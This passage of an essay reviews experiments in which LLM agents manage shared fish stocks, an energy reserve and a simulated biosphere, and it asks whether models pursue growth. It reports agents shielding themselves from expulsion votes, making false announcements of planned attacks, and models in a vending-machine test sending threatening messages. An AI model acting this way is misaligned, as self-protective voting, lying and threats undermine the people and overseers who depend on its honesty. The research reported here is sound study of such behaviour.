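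A catch of 28 units can feed exactly four agents. The agents worked out that a smaller group could survive, and often proposed laws to expel someone, but they rarely passed one. Across all three lakes, only 1.6% of the expulsion laws passed when a preview named the agent to be expelled. To test why, Rehm put one law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview immediately named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen in some later crisis. The agents also protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would expel another agent, but only 3% when they would expel Qwen itself.

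These groups needed to use less, and they failed for reasons that have little to do with wanting growth. Many people would also hesitate to expel a neighbour to save a village. When Rehm gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units, success on the smallest lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In nearly all the successful runs, the agents kept all five members by sharing the reserve.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar weakness with electricity. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) drew on a shared energy reserve and were told to keep their own power supply running. The reserve refilled itself, but more slowly once the agents had drained it too far. All three models preserved it when the agents' total demand was at or below its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all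 three drained the reserve too far and left themselves with less power later.

The models could have avoided this by cutting some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that ideal agents who valued service in the next round at 95% of service in the current one would have kept the reserve healthy, whether they planned together or each looked after itself. The models behaved more like agents who valued future service much less.

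That comparison describes what happened to the reserve, but doesn't show that the models were weighing the present against the future. They also couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken, which would make restraint difficult for anyone. Still, the agents drained the reserve just by trying to maintain their existing supplies, which shows that a group can exhaust a resource even if no member is trying to expand.

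### A biosphere that doesn't grow back

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues gave models a false belief about an environmental limit. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini play a game in which each controls some polluting industry, some green industry and an army. Polluting industry and large armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. Each copy can attack its neighbours to take their industry. A copy wins by surviving 40 turns or by eliminating all the others.

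Bhandary and colleagues told the agents in the instructions that green industry could restore the biosphere, but nothing in the simulation could. The agents resembled a government that expects a future technology to repair the damage from present growth. The researchers never ran a version in which the agents knew the truth, so the experiment can't show how much damage the false belief caused.

It does show the effect of letting agents see their neighbours' resources. When they couldn't, they destroyed the biosphere in most runs, and on average only 3.5% of it remained at the end. That average rose to 22.6% when they could, even though attacks almost tripled.

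Telling agents how much of the biosphere was left didn't lead them to preserve more of it. In runs that began with a large biosphere, agents that were told the current level preserved 57% of the biosphere, compared with 73% for agents that weren't told. The paper's detailed results show this greater depletion, although its abstract describes the opposite effect. When the biosphere started small, every run ended in extinction, whether or not the agents were told the level.

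Using more of a plentiful biosphere may have been reasonable, because the agents got no credit for whatever remained after the 40th and last turn. That reason wouldn't apply on a real planet, where the future has no such cutoff.

### Profit on request

Models running simulated businesses are instructed to make money, which gives them a reason to grow that is separate from their own values. The models acting as hedge fund managers in *Inherited Goal Drift* pursued profit because that was their job. Employers want this from an employee, but it also means that an owner who wants endless expansion could probably get a model to try for it.

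Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare their results with a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, in which models ran a vending machine business for a long time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot an order or misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. Some models sent increasingly threatening messages when things went badly. These failures are not good examples of relentless growth, though newer models are far better at long tasks.

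To test whether models pursue business growth without being told to, researchers would need a different instruction. They could tell a model to earn enough to pay the owner's rent and keep the machine stocked, then, once it had done both, give it a chance to open ten more machines. If it expanded anyway, they could check whether it was seeking a safety margin, copying how businesses usually behave in its training text, or pursuing growth for its own sake. If it asked the owner first, that would suggest it treated expansion as the owner's decision.

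### What models say about growth

There seems to be no systematic study of language models' answers to questions about endless GDP growth, degrowth or environmental limits. Researchers could run one cheaply by asking many models whether rich countries should keep growing their economies, varying the wording, and comparing the answers with surveys of the public and of economists. This would at least show which side of the human argument the models' answers tend to repeat.

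AI systems' answers about growth could depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Rehm's experiment, changing one sentence of framing raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A model that praised degrowth when asked about melting glaciers might praise growth when asked about poverty, and both answers could be sensible.

Models' actions don't always match their statements. Bhandary and colleagues had agents announce whom they planned to attack next, and 44% of the announcements were false even when nobody had given the agents permission to lie. Some of these agents may have changed plans, since the researchers counted any mismatch as a lie. Even so, a study of attitudes to growth should give each model something to manage as well as questions to answer. A model that recommends living within limits and then uses up the reserve would be more worrying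 than one that recommends growth but leaves enough fish in the lake.
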